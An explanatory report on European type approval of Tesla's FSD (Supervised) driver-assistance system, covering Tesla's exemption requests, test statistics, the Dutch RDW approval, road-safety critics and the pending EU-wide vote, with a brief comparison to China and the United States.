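In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a system. United Nations Regulation 171 sets the rules for driver assistance systems like Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which doesn't comply with them. In *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators, Tesla argues that a network trained to imitate good driving doesn't fit rules written for deterministic software.

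It asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads. The other three would allow manoeuvres while the driver seems distracted, faster cornering, and driving above the detected speed limit to match traffic. None of the five changes how well the car has to recognise traffic lights.

European law allows such exemptions under Article 39 of its vehicle-approval regulation if the applicant shows at least an equivalent level of safety, as the Finnish agency Traficom (2026) explains. Tesla's evidence includes more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was an encounter with something like a traffic light or a crossing, and there were no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, this would put the rate of such events below about 1 in 77,000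 tests, but they weren't independent because the cars kept driving the same routes.

The ordinary pass rates were lower, at 99.2% for intersections and 99.7% for crosswalks. One in 125 intersection tests and about one in 330 crosswalk tests failed, so neither result meets a standard of one failure in 1,000. However, Tesla counted none of the failures as critical to safety.

The file covers lighting only in broad terms. Tesla says its fleet-wide collision studies do not control for time of day or lighting conditions, but it splits the fixed-route results by day, night and twilight.

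The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it did more than 1,000 of its own test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. This was a serious examination, but 1,000 runs spread over many road types leave few for any one kind of scene. RDW's account doesn't mention coloured light or decorations.

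RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas then covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It published that figure after a parliamentary debate in June, so the cars had probably driven past hardly any Christmas lights. For now, Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of every year, so RDW should receive December's data early in 2027.

American experience can't fill the gap. RDW says that the US and European versions of the software are not comparable one-to-one.

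The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposes the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it told RDW that the system appears to go beyond even the next planned amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to allowing hands-off driving in cities based on one country's approval.

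On 3 November 2026, RDW approved a cut from 50% to 10% in the margin by which the car may exceed a speed limit, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. This may not fix the error Johanna.be found. If the margin applies to the limit the car is using, a car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone could still drive at 55 km/h.

Twelve European countries now permit the system, which Tesla has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*. Italy is the latest, bringing the share of EU residents covered to nearly 30%. A vote on EU-wide approval was due on 6 October but has been delayed. It may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states with 65% of the population, so the countries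 that already permit the system don't have enough votes on their own.

### Cars without a supervising driver, China and the United States

UN rules for automated driving, where nobody supervises the car, rely more on the maker's own safety case, which must argue that the system is safe in the conditions it will meet. Authorities check this argument through audits, tests and reports from cars in use. As under ISO 21448, whether a red-lit house is considered therefore depends largely on the maker's list of scenarios.

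China's GB 44721-2026 also concerns automated driving systems. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, while voluntary ones carry GB/T.

The United States has no approval step of this kind. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as RDW notes in its comparison of the two systems. NHTSA's investigations of red-light violations and of crashes in poor visibility (EA26002) both began after incidents on the road. No incident involving a decorated house has been confirmed, so NHTSA has none to investigate, and a US carmaker would test for such houses only if it chose to.
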